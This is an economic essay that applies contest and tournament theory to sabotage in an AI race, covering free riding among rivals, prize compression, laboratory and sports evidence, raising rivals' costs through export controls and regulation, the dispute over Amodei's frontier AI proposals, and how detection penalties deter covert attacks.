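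Sometimes only the strongest player sabotages. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models a knockout contest in which players can interfere with the semi-final they are not in. When the strongest player meets the third-strongest, and the second-strongest meets the weakest, there is an equilibrium in which only the strongest interferes. The strongest player helps the weakest so much that the weakest wins the other semi-final more often than not. The other players do not interfere because they have too little to gain from an easier final. This equilibrium requires the strongest player to value the prize sufficiently more than the second-strongest does, and under another pairing nobody interferes. A leading AI developer might similarly support a weak competitor of the rival it most expects to face later.

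*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that offering several prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker opponents. A contestant who only needs to avoid last place has more reason to stay ahead of someone else than to catch the leader. If second place in AI is commercially valuable, trailing firms may attack each other instead of the leader.

### Who would pay to hold back an AI leader?

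When one developer leads and several follow, the followers all gain if somebody disrupts the leader. In the ratio form, they share the benefit in proportion to their own chances of winning:

saboteur's share of the leader's loss = saboteur's chance / (1 − leader's chance)

Both chances are from before the attack. In the hypothetical cases below, the prize is worth 100 to each competitor, the leader has half the total output, and an attack destroys half of the leader's output. All competitors have already chosen their effort.

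| Followers' outputs, against the leader's 50 | Gain to each follower | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| One with 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Two with 30 and 20 | 10 and 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Five with 10 each | 3.3 | 16.7 |

If the attack costs 8, a single rival would carry it out. With two followers, only the larger would act alone, and the smaller would benefit without contributing. With five followers, nobody would act alone, even though the group as a whole would gain more than twice what the attack costs. If the attack cost 5 and there were two followers, either would be willing to act, but each would rather wait for the other.

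This makes sabotage between AI companies less likely when several of them are serious contenders, even without the risk of prosecution. However, the formula assumes that removing the leader leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If only the second-placed company could realistically take the lead, it would get nearly all the benefit and have almost as much reason to attack as in a two-company race.

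A coalition can overcome the problem if its members agree how to share the cost. Three of the five small followers could each pay 2.7 and gain 3.3, while the other two would gain 3.3 without paying. A member therefore has reason to stay only if it believes the attack would not go ahead without it. Larger coalitions are harder to hold together because any one member could leave and still expect the attack to happen.

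When members of a group act independently, one of them may end up doing all the work. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, two regions compete to host something like an airport, which some residents want and others do not. Residents can support or sabotage their own region's bid. In an equilibrium without sabotage, only the resident of each region who values the airport most makes any effort, and in one with sabotage, only the resident who would suffer most does. The others do nothing because that resident continues until more effort is not worthwhile, and by then it would be even less worthwhile for them.

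The sabotage in that model comes from within the group, but the same reasoning applies to states that would all benefit from disrupting a common rival. That reasoning assumes that each additional unit of effort is equally burdensome. If the first steps were easy and later ones increasingly burdensome, several states would contribute.

A state can have the most at stake without being the closest to winning. The standard model treats losing as equally bad whoever wins, but a government may fear one particular winner, such as a hostile neighbour. Suppose one of the five small followers would lose an extra 30 if the present leader won. The attack lowers the leader's chance of winning by 16.7 percentage points, which is worth another 5 to that state. Its total gain is then 8.3, which exceeds the attack's full cost of 8, so it would be willing to attack alone. Other states might share its fear,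 but they would not need to help if they expected it to act anyway.

Sabotaging the leader can move a strong follower into first place, where it becomes the most attractive target for the next attack. For example, if sabotage cuts the leader's output from 50 to 25, a follower with an output of 30 takes the lead. This gives a strong follower a reason to hesitate that a weak one doesn't have.

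## How the gap between winning and losing drives sabotage

A saboteur's gain is the rise in its chance of winning multiplied by the prize gap, so narrowing the gap weakens the motive for sabotage. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) applies this idea to pay within firms. Where pay depends on how workers compare with each other, a wide gap rewards them for harming colleagues as well as for working. Lazear called such behaviour "industrial politics" and concluded that firms do well to compress wages somewhat, making the gap smaller than would otherwise be best. Personnel managers often give a different reason for fairly equal pay, which is that it keeps staff on good terms. Lazear thought this far from obvious, since the better workers may resent earning little more than the rest.

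Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Microsoft under chief executive Steve Ballmer. The company ranked employees against each other and gave bonuses and promotions to those at the top, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer said people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". Employees also withheld information to keep colleagues from getting ahead.

### How far to narrow the gap

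An invented example in the rank-order form shows how much compression is worthwhile. Two workers compete, and the output of each is

own effort − rival's sabotage + luck

Making e units of effort costs a worker e²/2, and s units of sabotage cost k × s²/2. The number k measures how much more burdensome sabotage is than the same amount of effort. Write g for the prize gap multiplied by the density of luck, which is the value to an evenly placed worker of getting one more unit ahead. A worker can get one unit ahead either by producing it or by destroying one of the rival's, so each chooses

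e = g

s = g/k

Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to the employer. The employer must also pay workers enough to make up for the burden of their effort and sabotage, or they would take other jobs. Its surplus per worker is then

g(1 − 1/k) − (g²/2)(1 + 1/k)

and this is largest when

g = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

| k | Best g | Effort | Sabotage | Output left | Surplus | Surplus if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
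| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| No sabotage possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With k = 3, the best prize gap g is half of what it would be without sabotage. If each worker's luck has a standard deviation of 10, the best gap is about 18 instead of 35. An employer who ignored sabotage and kept the gap at 35 would earn no surplus. With k = 1, the employer should pay everyone the same, because any gap would cause as much destruction as extra output.

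Compression does not raise output in this example. When k = 3 and g falls from 1 to 0.5, the output left per worker falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The employer gains because the burden it must pay for falls further, from 0.67 to 0.17. Amegashie writes that compression may increase output in Lazear's model, but this requires sabotage to respond more strongly to the gap than effort does, which could happen if extra effort became exhausting faster than extra sabotage did. So the claim that a smaller prize would make an AI race less wasteful is easier to defend than the claim that it would speed up research.

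### Keeping rivals apart

Lazear's other remedies make sabotage harder without changing the gap. Before its break-up, the telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries instead of its head office. According to Amegashie, Lazear's explanation was that rivals working together at head office seemed to sabotage each other more. In the example, separating the workers raises k. If k rises from 3 to 9, the best g goes up from 0.5 to 0.8 and the employer's surplus more than doubles. A firm whose staff cannot easily reach one another can therefore benefit from larger differences in pay.

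Hiring from outside has a different effect, because employees can hardly sabotage someone who has not joined the firm. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 article by Chen, which argues that outside candidates make productive effort more attractive, since effort improves an employee's chances against everyone, while sabotage helps only against insiders. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a serious competitor whose facilities nobody can find or reach. Attacking any visible rival would then be less valuable.

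Lazear also advised firms to consider their workers' personalities. If promotion depends on beating colleagues, aggressive people, whom he called hawks, will come to dominate the upper ranks. Bonuses for a manager's own results may then be safer than prizes for outdoing other managers. Firms can't easily keep hawks out, though, because a hawk has no reason to avoid an employer that wants only doves.

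### Laboratory tournaments

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. In Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, four participants competed as workers, and both effort and sabotage rose with the winner's prize. Workers facing low prizes sabotaged more when another participant, acting as the employer, had chosen the prizes than when the experimenters had. But total pay rose with the winner's prize, so the experiment could not show whether workers were responding to the gap between winning and losing or to the higher pay.

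Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, separated the two. They divided 336 students into groups of one employer and three workers, who played 30 rounds together. In most versions, the employer chose total wages of 300 or 600 and a prize gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. Workers then chose their effort and sabotage, and each unit of sabotage took one unit of output from each rival. The table compares the predicted and observed effects of widening the gap by one unit.

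| Change per unit of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +0.292 | +0.110 |
| Sabotage | +0.083 | +0.041 |
| Output | +0.125 | +0.030 |

Effort and sabotage both increased with the gap, as Lazear's theory implies, but effort increased by only 38% of the predicted amount and sabotage by 49%. The gain in output was therefore only about a quarter of what the theory predicted. Raising total wages increased effort but left sabotage unchanged.

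The employers behaved much as Lazear recommended. When sabotage was impossible, they chose a positive prize gap about 85% of the time, and their most common choice was the widest gap with the lower wages. When sabotage was possible, they chose a positive gap only 59% of the time. They were more cautious than the theory required, because the widest gap would still have been best for an employer whose workers cared only about money.

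Workers on equal, fixed wages still chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average, although it cost them money and could not raise their pay. Average sabotage across all contracts fell from 9.5 units to 7.1 when the instructions called the activity "sabotage" and described the participants as an employer and employees.

Letting the employer and workers exchange messages had a larger effect. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 4.4 and output more than doubled, as groups often agreed on high, equal wages in return for hard work. But by the last round, communication no longer had a detectable effect on effort or sabotage. This suggests that informal agreements in an AI race may fail if the competitors expect one decisive breakthrough to end the race.

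In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students work in groups of eight for half an hour, printing letters and putting them in envelopes they addressed by hand. Each student earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournaments the best performer also received $25. The students then counted and rated one another's work. In one version of the tournament, these reports affected pay and the choice of winner, so a student could sabotage rivals by marking them down. A postal worker independently counted the envelopes and rated their quality.

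| Version | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by postal worker | Adjusted for quality by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, peers' reports ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, peers' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output only when rivals' reports had no effect. When the reports did have an effect, students made fewer envelopes than they had without any bonus. Only 60% of them expected an honest count, and these expectations accounted for the fall in quality-adjusted output.

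In the example with k, workers make the same effort whether or not they expect sabotage, because each unit they produce still puts them one unit further ahead. In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, however, low reports also reduced the basic payment for each envelope, so some students may have slowed down because of the lower pay rather than because they had less hope of winning the bonus. The closest parallel in AI is sabotage that destroys part of whatever a developer builds and so lowers the return on every further investment.

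### Cheaper fouls and bigger prizes in sport

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) tested the effect of penalties for sabotage using 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 judo world championships. Judo referees give a penalty called a shido for minor offences, many of which obstruct the opponent, such as bending back a finger to break a grip. Until 2009, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent the lowest score. The sport's governing body then abolished that score, and the first shido became only a warning. The consequences of later shidos stayed the same.

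The share of fighters with no shido fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, as the example predicts when k falls. The figures count penalties, not fouls, so part of the rise could have come from referees becoming more willing to penalise a first offence once it no longer affected the score.

Spanish football widened the prize gap in the 1995–96 season by awarding three points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one, so the reward for turning a draw into a win doubled. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study in which Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that, after the change, teams fielded more attackers and defenders but fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. The researchers compared the league with another competition in which the same teams played for unchanged rewards, so a general trend towards rougher football is an unlikely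 explanation. Corral and colleagues found that teams in a winning position also became more likely to have a player sent off after the change.

According to Carpenter and colleagues, the extra attacking and dirty play produced no net change in scoring. This result resembles the contests in which sabotage destroys a fraction of output and a larger prize leaves effective output the same. It fits less well with this section's example, where a wider gap always raises output if k is above 1.

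There is less evidence outside sport. Drago and Garvey's survey of Australian employees found that workers helped each other less when promotion was worth more. Refusing to help is a mild form of harm, and Harbring and Irlenbusch warn that employees had no particular incentive to answer such sensitive questions truthfully. Evidence from political advertisements points in the same direction as the survey's finding.

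These studies give good reason to expect more sabotage between AI competitors when the prize is larger or sabotage takes less effort or risk. They do not show how much more, because the risks are so different. A footballer who commits a foul will probably be seen by the referee and risks a booking, whereas a government that attacks a foreign data centre may never be identified, or may start a war.

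### Whether a closer race invites more sabotage

In the rank-order form, a closer race should bring more effort and more sabotage, because one more unit of output or sabotage changes the chance of winning most when the competitors are level. If one worker in the example has a head start of 10 units, and each worker's luck again has a standard deviation of 10, both workers' effort and sabotage fall to 78% of their level in an even contest. A head start of 20 units cuts them to 37%.

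Evidence from British horse racing suggests that sabotage is more common when competitors are evenly matched. Handicap races even up the field by making better horses carry more weight. Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 races run in 2010 and counted interference, such as bumping another horse or forcing it off its line, as sabotage. There were 2,564 alleged cases, and 847 led to a guilty verdict. Handicapping made the top-ranked horse less likely to win, as intended, but it also made interference more likely. Interference was less common when the horses differed greatly in ability. Similarly, Corral and colleagues found that players in Spanish football were generally less likely to be sent off when one team was several goals ahead.

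Other evidence seems to conflict with this. *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, used betting odds to measure how uneven each of 765 matches in Germany's top football division was. Uneven matches were less intense, as the theory predicts, but the weaker team relied more on fouls, as lower-ranked fighters do in judo. In the envelope experiment, students systematically undercounted the output only of rivals who had produced more than they had, and the undercount grew with the difference. A rival four envelopes ahead lost about one in the count on average.

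The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Prinz and colleagues used each team's share of the fouls in a match, so the weaker team's share can rise while the total falls. The envelope experiment had eight competitors, which gave a saboteur good reason to single out the strongest. Competitors could also undercount a rival's work without penalty, whereas a jockey who interferes with another horse risks one.

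There is still disagreement over how a growing lead affects sabotage by the trailing side. In the example, both sides reduce sabotage equally because they face the same costs. But if weaker sides sabotage more because productive effort gains them less, a growing lead could lead the trailing side to sabotage more while the leader sabotages less. An AI developer without access to advanced chips might be in this position, because extra research money would bring it little progress.

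Timing can also reverse the prediction. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kräkel in which players first decide whether to help or sabotage each other and then choose their effort. A player may avoid sabotage, or even help the opponent, because an even contest would force both to work harder later. A trailing developer might likewise avoid sabotaging the leader if it expected a closer race to force it to spend more to keep up.

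So anyone who claims that a close AI race is more dangerous needs to specify whose sabotage they mean. The evidence fits better with the claim that total sabotage is higher when competitors are level than with the claim that the one behind sabotages less.

### Sharing the prize in AI

Wage compression in an AI race would mean giving the loser part of the benefits. The table applies this to the first two-player example, with the winner giving the loser part of the prize. As before, the prize is 100, a unit of sabotage costs 5, and the first unit halves the rival's output.

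| Winner hands over | Prize gap | Effort | Cost of sabotage | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 45 |

Each unit the winner hands to the loser narrows the gap by two. Sabotage stops once the winner gives up 40, although it still keeps 60. Effective output is 5 in every row, so sharing does not reduce progress here. It only removes effort that sabotage would have destroyed. In the rank-order example, by contrast, handing over 30 would cut effort, sabotage and surviving output by 60% each. A proposal to share the benefits of AI could therefore slow research a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether sabotage destroys a fixed amount or a fraction of what rivals build.

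In the closest workplace model, *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010), a commitment to pay all team members the same removes their incentive to sabotage teammates, even if they differ in ability. But the team's owner makes that commitment, and rival states have no equivalent of that owner. Within one country, however, a government could divide a large AI contract among several firms instead of awarding it all to the best one.

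Money may also fail to narrow the gap that matters most. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval in which participants on fixed wages sabotaged each other once they could learn their relative performance. Governments may care about rank for more serious reasons than pride, since a state that received 40% of the revenue from a rival's superintelligence would still face that rival's overwhelming military power.

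The winner must also keep its promise to pay the loser. Two firms could sign an enforceable contract or own shares in each other, although competition authorities might object. Between states, the winner would owe the payment only after gaining the power to refuse it. The leading state could instead share its technology during the race, so that the trailing state would not have to rely on a promise. But sharing would help the trailing state catch up, and if the horse-racing evidence is a guide, any remaining rivalry would then produce more sabotage.

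## Raising rivals' costs as nonviolent sabotage between firms

A firm can hold a rival back by making its inputs more expensive, without damaging anything the rival has built. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that this can be profitable even when the firm's own costs rise too. They contrasted it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells so cheaply that rivals leave the market. A predatory firm loses money at first and can only hope to earn it back later, whereas a firm that raises its rivals' costs gains as soon as they cut output, even if they all stay in business.

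### When it pays

Salop and Scheffman consider a dominant firm and many small rivals. The rivals sell as much as they profitably can at the going price, and the dominant firm supplies the remaining demand. It profits from a cost-raising strategy if, at its present output x*,

rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own average cost

or, in symbols, Δp(x*) > ΔAC(x*).

How far the price rises depends on how customers and rivals respond. If the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) goes up by ΔMC, then

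Δp = ΔMC × s/(s + d)

Here, if the price rose by 1, the rivals would supply s more units and customers would buy d fewer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dominant firm sells 60 units at a price of 10 and an average cost of 7, so it earns 180. Its rivals sell 40 units, s is 15 and d is 5. The firm then raises its rivals' marginal cost by 2 and its own average cost by 0.5. It can now sell its 60 units at 11.5 each and earn 240. If it instead charges 11, it sells 70 units and earns 245, while its rivals' sales drop to 25. But if customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the firm could not charge more and would only have raised its own costs.

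Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised everyone's costs. The dominant firms relied more on machinery than their small competitors did, so higher wages hurt them less.

In a contest, the gain comes from a better chance of winning, so it does not depend on customers paying more. In the two-player ratio form, let firm 1 pay c₁ for each unit of effort and firm 2 pay c₂. Firm 1 then wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂) and nets

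V × (c₂/(c₁ + c₂))²

Total effort is V/(c₁ + c₂). The table uses a hypothetical prize of 100 and leaves out what firm 1 pays to raise its rival's cost.

| c₁ | c₂ | Firm 1 nets | Firm 2 nets | Total effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 36 | 16 | 40 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 37 | 49.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |

Only the ratio of the two firms' costs affects their payoffs, so Firm 1 gains whenever it raises its rival's cost by a larger percentage than its own. If both costs rise by half, neither firm is worse off, but total effort falls by a third.

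### The cost to everyone else

In the second row, the two firms together net 52 instead of 50 but do a fifth less research. If each unit of research is worth 2 to the public, the public loses 20 while the firms gain 2. The loss keeps growing with the prize in models like Amegashie's, where raising the prize past a threshold increases sabotage but not productive effort.

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that societies differ less in their supply of enterprising people than in what those people do. Relative rewards heavily influence whether they innovate or turn to unproductive activities such as lobbying for privileges. Baumol discussed the sabotage of rivals' research in a 1992 article. By the 1990 argument, society loses both the research that saboteurs prevent and the innovations they could have produced themselves. The table omits the second loss.

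The fall in effort from 50 to 40 is a loss only if the effort was worth having. People who think AI research is moving dangerously fast might welcome the fall, whatever firm 1's motive.

### Inputs a rival needs

Exclusive contracts can deny a rival supplies. *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in the *AEI Journal on Government and Society*, recounts the allegation that in 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa paid electric utilities to refuse power to its competitors. Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. An AI developer could similarly pay a chipmaker or cloud company not to serve a rival. The rival's marginal cost would rise if the remaining suppliers were more expensive or worse. The rival could respond by designing its own chips, building data centres or signing long contracts early. Such a contract can single out one rival, unlike an attack on a supplier that all rivals share.

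Many exclusive deals bind the customer rather than the supplier. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it settled for a right of first refusal on new capacity. Such exclusivity takes business from other cloud companies but does not stop other AI developers from renting computers.

Access to models is also an input, because many firms build products on a competitor's model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf steered its users towards Google's Gemini. More recently, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* mentions Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development. Losing the best model raises the marginal cost of each task for which the next-best model is slower or less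 reliable. A supplier may have other reasons to restrict access, such as scarce computing power or fear of misuse.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, limit how much a firm can harm its rivals by raising their costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, noted that the start-ups Cursor and Thinking Machines had both built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting to prevent this by having such models labelled as products of intellectual property theft. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

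Hiring away a rival's staff immediately deprives it of people and makes replacements more expensive. In 2025 Meta tried to recruit OpenAI researchers with signing bonuses that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put at $100 million. The rival can respond by matching the pay, training junior staff or giving more of the work to AI. Bidding for researchers is ordinary competition if the new employer needs them, but it becomes sabotage if the employer hires more than it can use so that other firms can't have them. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) analysed this kind of "overbuying" for inputs in general.

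### Courts and export controls

A lawsuit mainly imposes a fixed cost, because the legal bill is much the same whether the rival trains one model or five. In the ratio form, a fixed cost does not change how much effort is worthwhile unless it makes the rival drop out. But a court order can raise marginal cost, for example by requiring the rival to pay for each book it uses in training. The rival can respond by settling, countersuing or switching to other data.

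A lawsuit may itself accuse another firm of raising rivals' costs. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's exclusive place on the iPhone deprived competitors of users and their data. If the claim is right, the contract between Apple and OpenAI obstructs competitors, but if it is baseless, the lawsuit may be obstructing the defendants.

Export controls use state power to raise foreign developers' marginal costs. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but it relented in July. If a developer can't get more chips at any price, the control caps quantity instead, which has a different effect on the rival's payoff. With the values in the first row of the table, if firm 2 can buy no more than 10 units of effort at the normal price, firm 1's best reply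 is to spend 21.6. Firm 1 then wins 68% of the time and nets 46.8. Doubling firm 2's unit cost gives firm 1 almost the same chance of winning, but leaves firm 2 with a net payoff of 11.1, compared with 21.6 under the cap, because the capped firm pays the normal price for what it gets.

A rival can adapt by stockpiling, smuggling, renting computers abroad, developing more efficient methods or building a domestic chip industry. A domestic industry may eventually bring the rival's costs down again, so a control that helps for three years could help very little over ten.

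Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it seeks an understanding with China on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills Amodei supports to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The third row of the table roughly illustrates the logic. Safety rules raise the American developer's cost to 1.2, but export controls raise the Chinese developer's to 1.5, so the American developer slows down and still improves its chance of winning. To China this would look like sabotage, even if the United States did it to make room for caution.

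### Telling obstruction from competition

Harm to a rival is weak evidence of sabotage, since a better product also harms rivals. Salop and Scheffman suggest checking whether the conduct profits the dominant firm, injures competitors and also harms consumers. A simpler test is whether the firm would still have acted if its rivals' costs had stayed the same. Alcoa, for example, would have had no reason to sign contracts with utilities whose power it did not buy. Chowdhury and Gürtler give an even clearer example from the 1890s, when the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders, without having to sell anything themselves.

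This check is harder to apply to lobbying. Salop and Scheffman observe that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, but the same standard can also make the product safer. The questions for a safety rule are whether it reduces a real danger, whether a cheaper rule would reduce it as much, and whose costs it raises most.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

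In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier AI (the most advanced models). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list its main elements as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next. Amodei also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. He wrote that the requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

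Most early theory dealt with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, but Sacks's mechanism is sound. Suppose two leaders with unit costs of 1 and a smaller firm with a unit cost of 1.5 compete for a prize of 100. The leaders net 18.4 each and the smaller firm nets 2. A new rule imposes a fixed cost of 3 on every competitor. The smaller firm would now lose money, so it quits, and the leaders net 22 each after paying for compliance. If the rule exempts the smaller firm, it stays and the leaders net only 15.4 each. A leader that wanted to get rid of competitors would therefore want the rule to apply to small firms.

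Much depends on where the threshold is set. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. According to EconoTimes, he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. A fixed threshold also covers more firms as computing gets cheaper. But Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

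Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Kahn adds that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, and that licensing need not lead to regulatory capture. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Amodei cites, apply from $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well this protects them. The venture capital firm a16z also prefers revenue limits, arguing in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that many other thresholds fail to spare small developers. However, a laboratory with billions from investors and no product would escape a revenue limit. Exemptions can also reduce safety,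 and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Critics have reason to examine Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company asking for a slower race is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the October draft from the opposite side to Sacks, arguing that it is so weak it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Hashim and Sacks could both be right, since light duties that reach far down the industry would suit a self-interested leader well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the backlash.

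The November proposals fit the charge of capture less well. The pause would mainly restrict companies that use the strongest models to build their successors, and a smaller developer outside the rule could catch up during it. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and says compliance should not protect a company from being sued. A firm using regulation to protect itself would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would spare small firms most of the fixed cost, but companies would pay only after the harm, and none could fully pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

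Even so, the largest laboratories' support for the plan is weak evidence of self-sacrifice. If a rule raises every frontier company's unit costs in the same proportion, as in the last row of the table, research slows and none of them loses anything. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September. In the model, the prize keeps its value while they wait, which is doubtful for companies with investors to satisfy. The text of an eventual bill would be a better test of regulatory capture. Sacks's objection is strong if the bill's audits and assessments apply to firms far behind the frontier that pose little danger, but it largely fails if they apply only to the leaders.

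## Hidden sabotage and the chance of being caught

The models described so far include only the cost of the sabotage itself. Chowdhury and Gürtler identify two further costs, the punishment if the saboteur is caught and the cost of hiding the sabotage.

### A penalty in the model

Let q be the chance that the victim or an authority identifies the saboteur, and F the penalty for each unit of sabotage when that happens. A risk-neutral saboteur then treats the cost of a unit as

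c + qF

In the first two-player example, where one unit halves the rival's output, each competitor's sabotage becomes

s = V/(4(c + qF)) − 1

and stops once c + qF reaches V/4. The table uses the same invented prize of 100 and the same c of 5.

| q | F | Cost per unit | Units of sabotage | Output destroyed | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 5 | 4 | 80% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 10 |
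| 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 0.67 | 40% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25 |

With a one-in-five chance of being identified, a penalty of 50 cuts sabotage from 4 units to 0.67, and a penalty of 100 ends it. Competitors gain from penalties even when they sometimes have to pay them. In the third row, each competitor spends 3.3 on sabotage and pays an average of 6.7 in penalties, for a total of 10, but would spend 20 on sabotage if there were no penalties.

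These results depend on a penalty that grows with the damage. Some penalties are fixed, such as a break in diplomatic relations, and a competitor that has decided to risk one has no reason to limit its sabotage. If the expected fixed penalty is 4, each competitor still does 4 units of sabotage, and its net payoff falls from 5 to 1. A contest without sabotage is stable only if the expected fixed penalty exceeds about 16, which is what a competitor would gain by sabotaging a rival that does no sabotage. At q = 0.2, the penalty itself must exceed about 82.

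Saboteurs can also pay to avoid detection. Suppose spending an extra 3 per unit of sabotage halves the chance of being caught, q, from 0.2 to 0.1. With the penalty F at 100, each unit then costs 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 instead of 25, and sabotage resumes at about 0.4 units. The penalty would have to rise to 170 to stop it.

### Noticing the damage and naming the culprit

A victim has to notice that somebody has done it harm before it can look for the culprit, so q is the product of two chances:

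q = chance of noticing × chance of then identifying the author

If these are 0.5 and 0.4, q is 0.2. Doubling either one stops sabotage at a penalty of 50.

Noticing sabotage also lets the victim repair the damage. Suppose the victim can undo everything it notices before the contest is decided. Half of all sabotage then achieves nothing, so the first unit is worth 12.5 to the saboteur instead of 25. That is less than its cost of 15, which includes the expected penalty, so nobody sabotages. If victims could never identify the culprit, the unit would cost only 5 and sabotage would still be worthwhile. Monitoring is therefore partly a form of hardening, and it helps even a victim that is unlikely to trace an attack.

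A drone strike on a data centre is certain to be noticed, so the attacker can hide only their identity. Someone who quietly degrades a training run may be able to hide the sabotage itself, which is more valuable to the attacker.

### What deniability buys and what it costs

A state that can plausibly deny an attack faces a lower expected penalty. Deniability also gives the victim's leaders a way to avoid retaliating, since they face less pressure at home to answer an attack they cannot prove.

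Hidden sabotage, however, can't show resolve. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses an escalation ladder that runs from small covert attacks to large open ones. Moving up this ladder might convince a rival of the attacker's determination and give the rival a chance to back down. But covert attacks can do this only if the rival recognises them as attacks. If the rival's engineers blame a failed training run on faulty chips, their government won't see the failure as a sign of the attacker's resolve.

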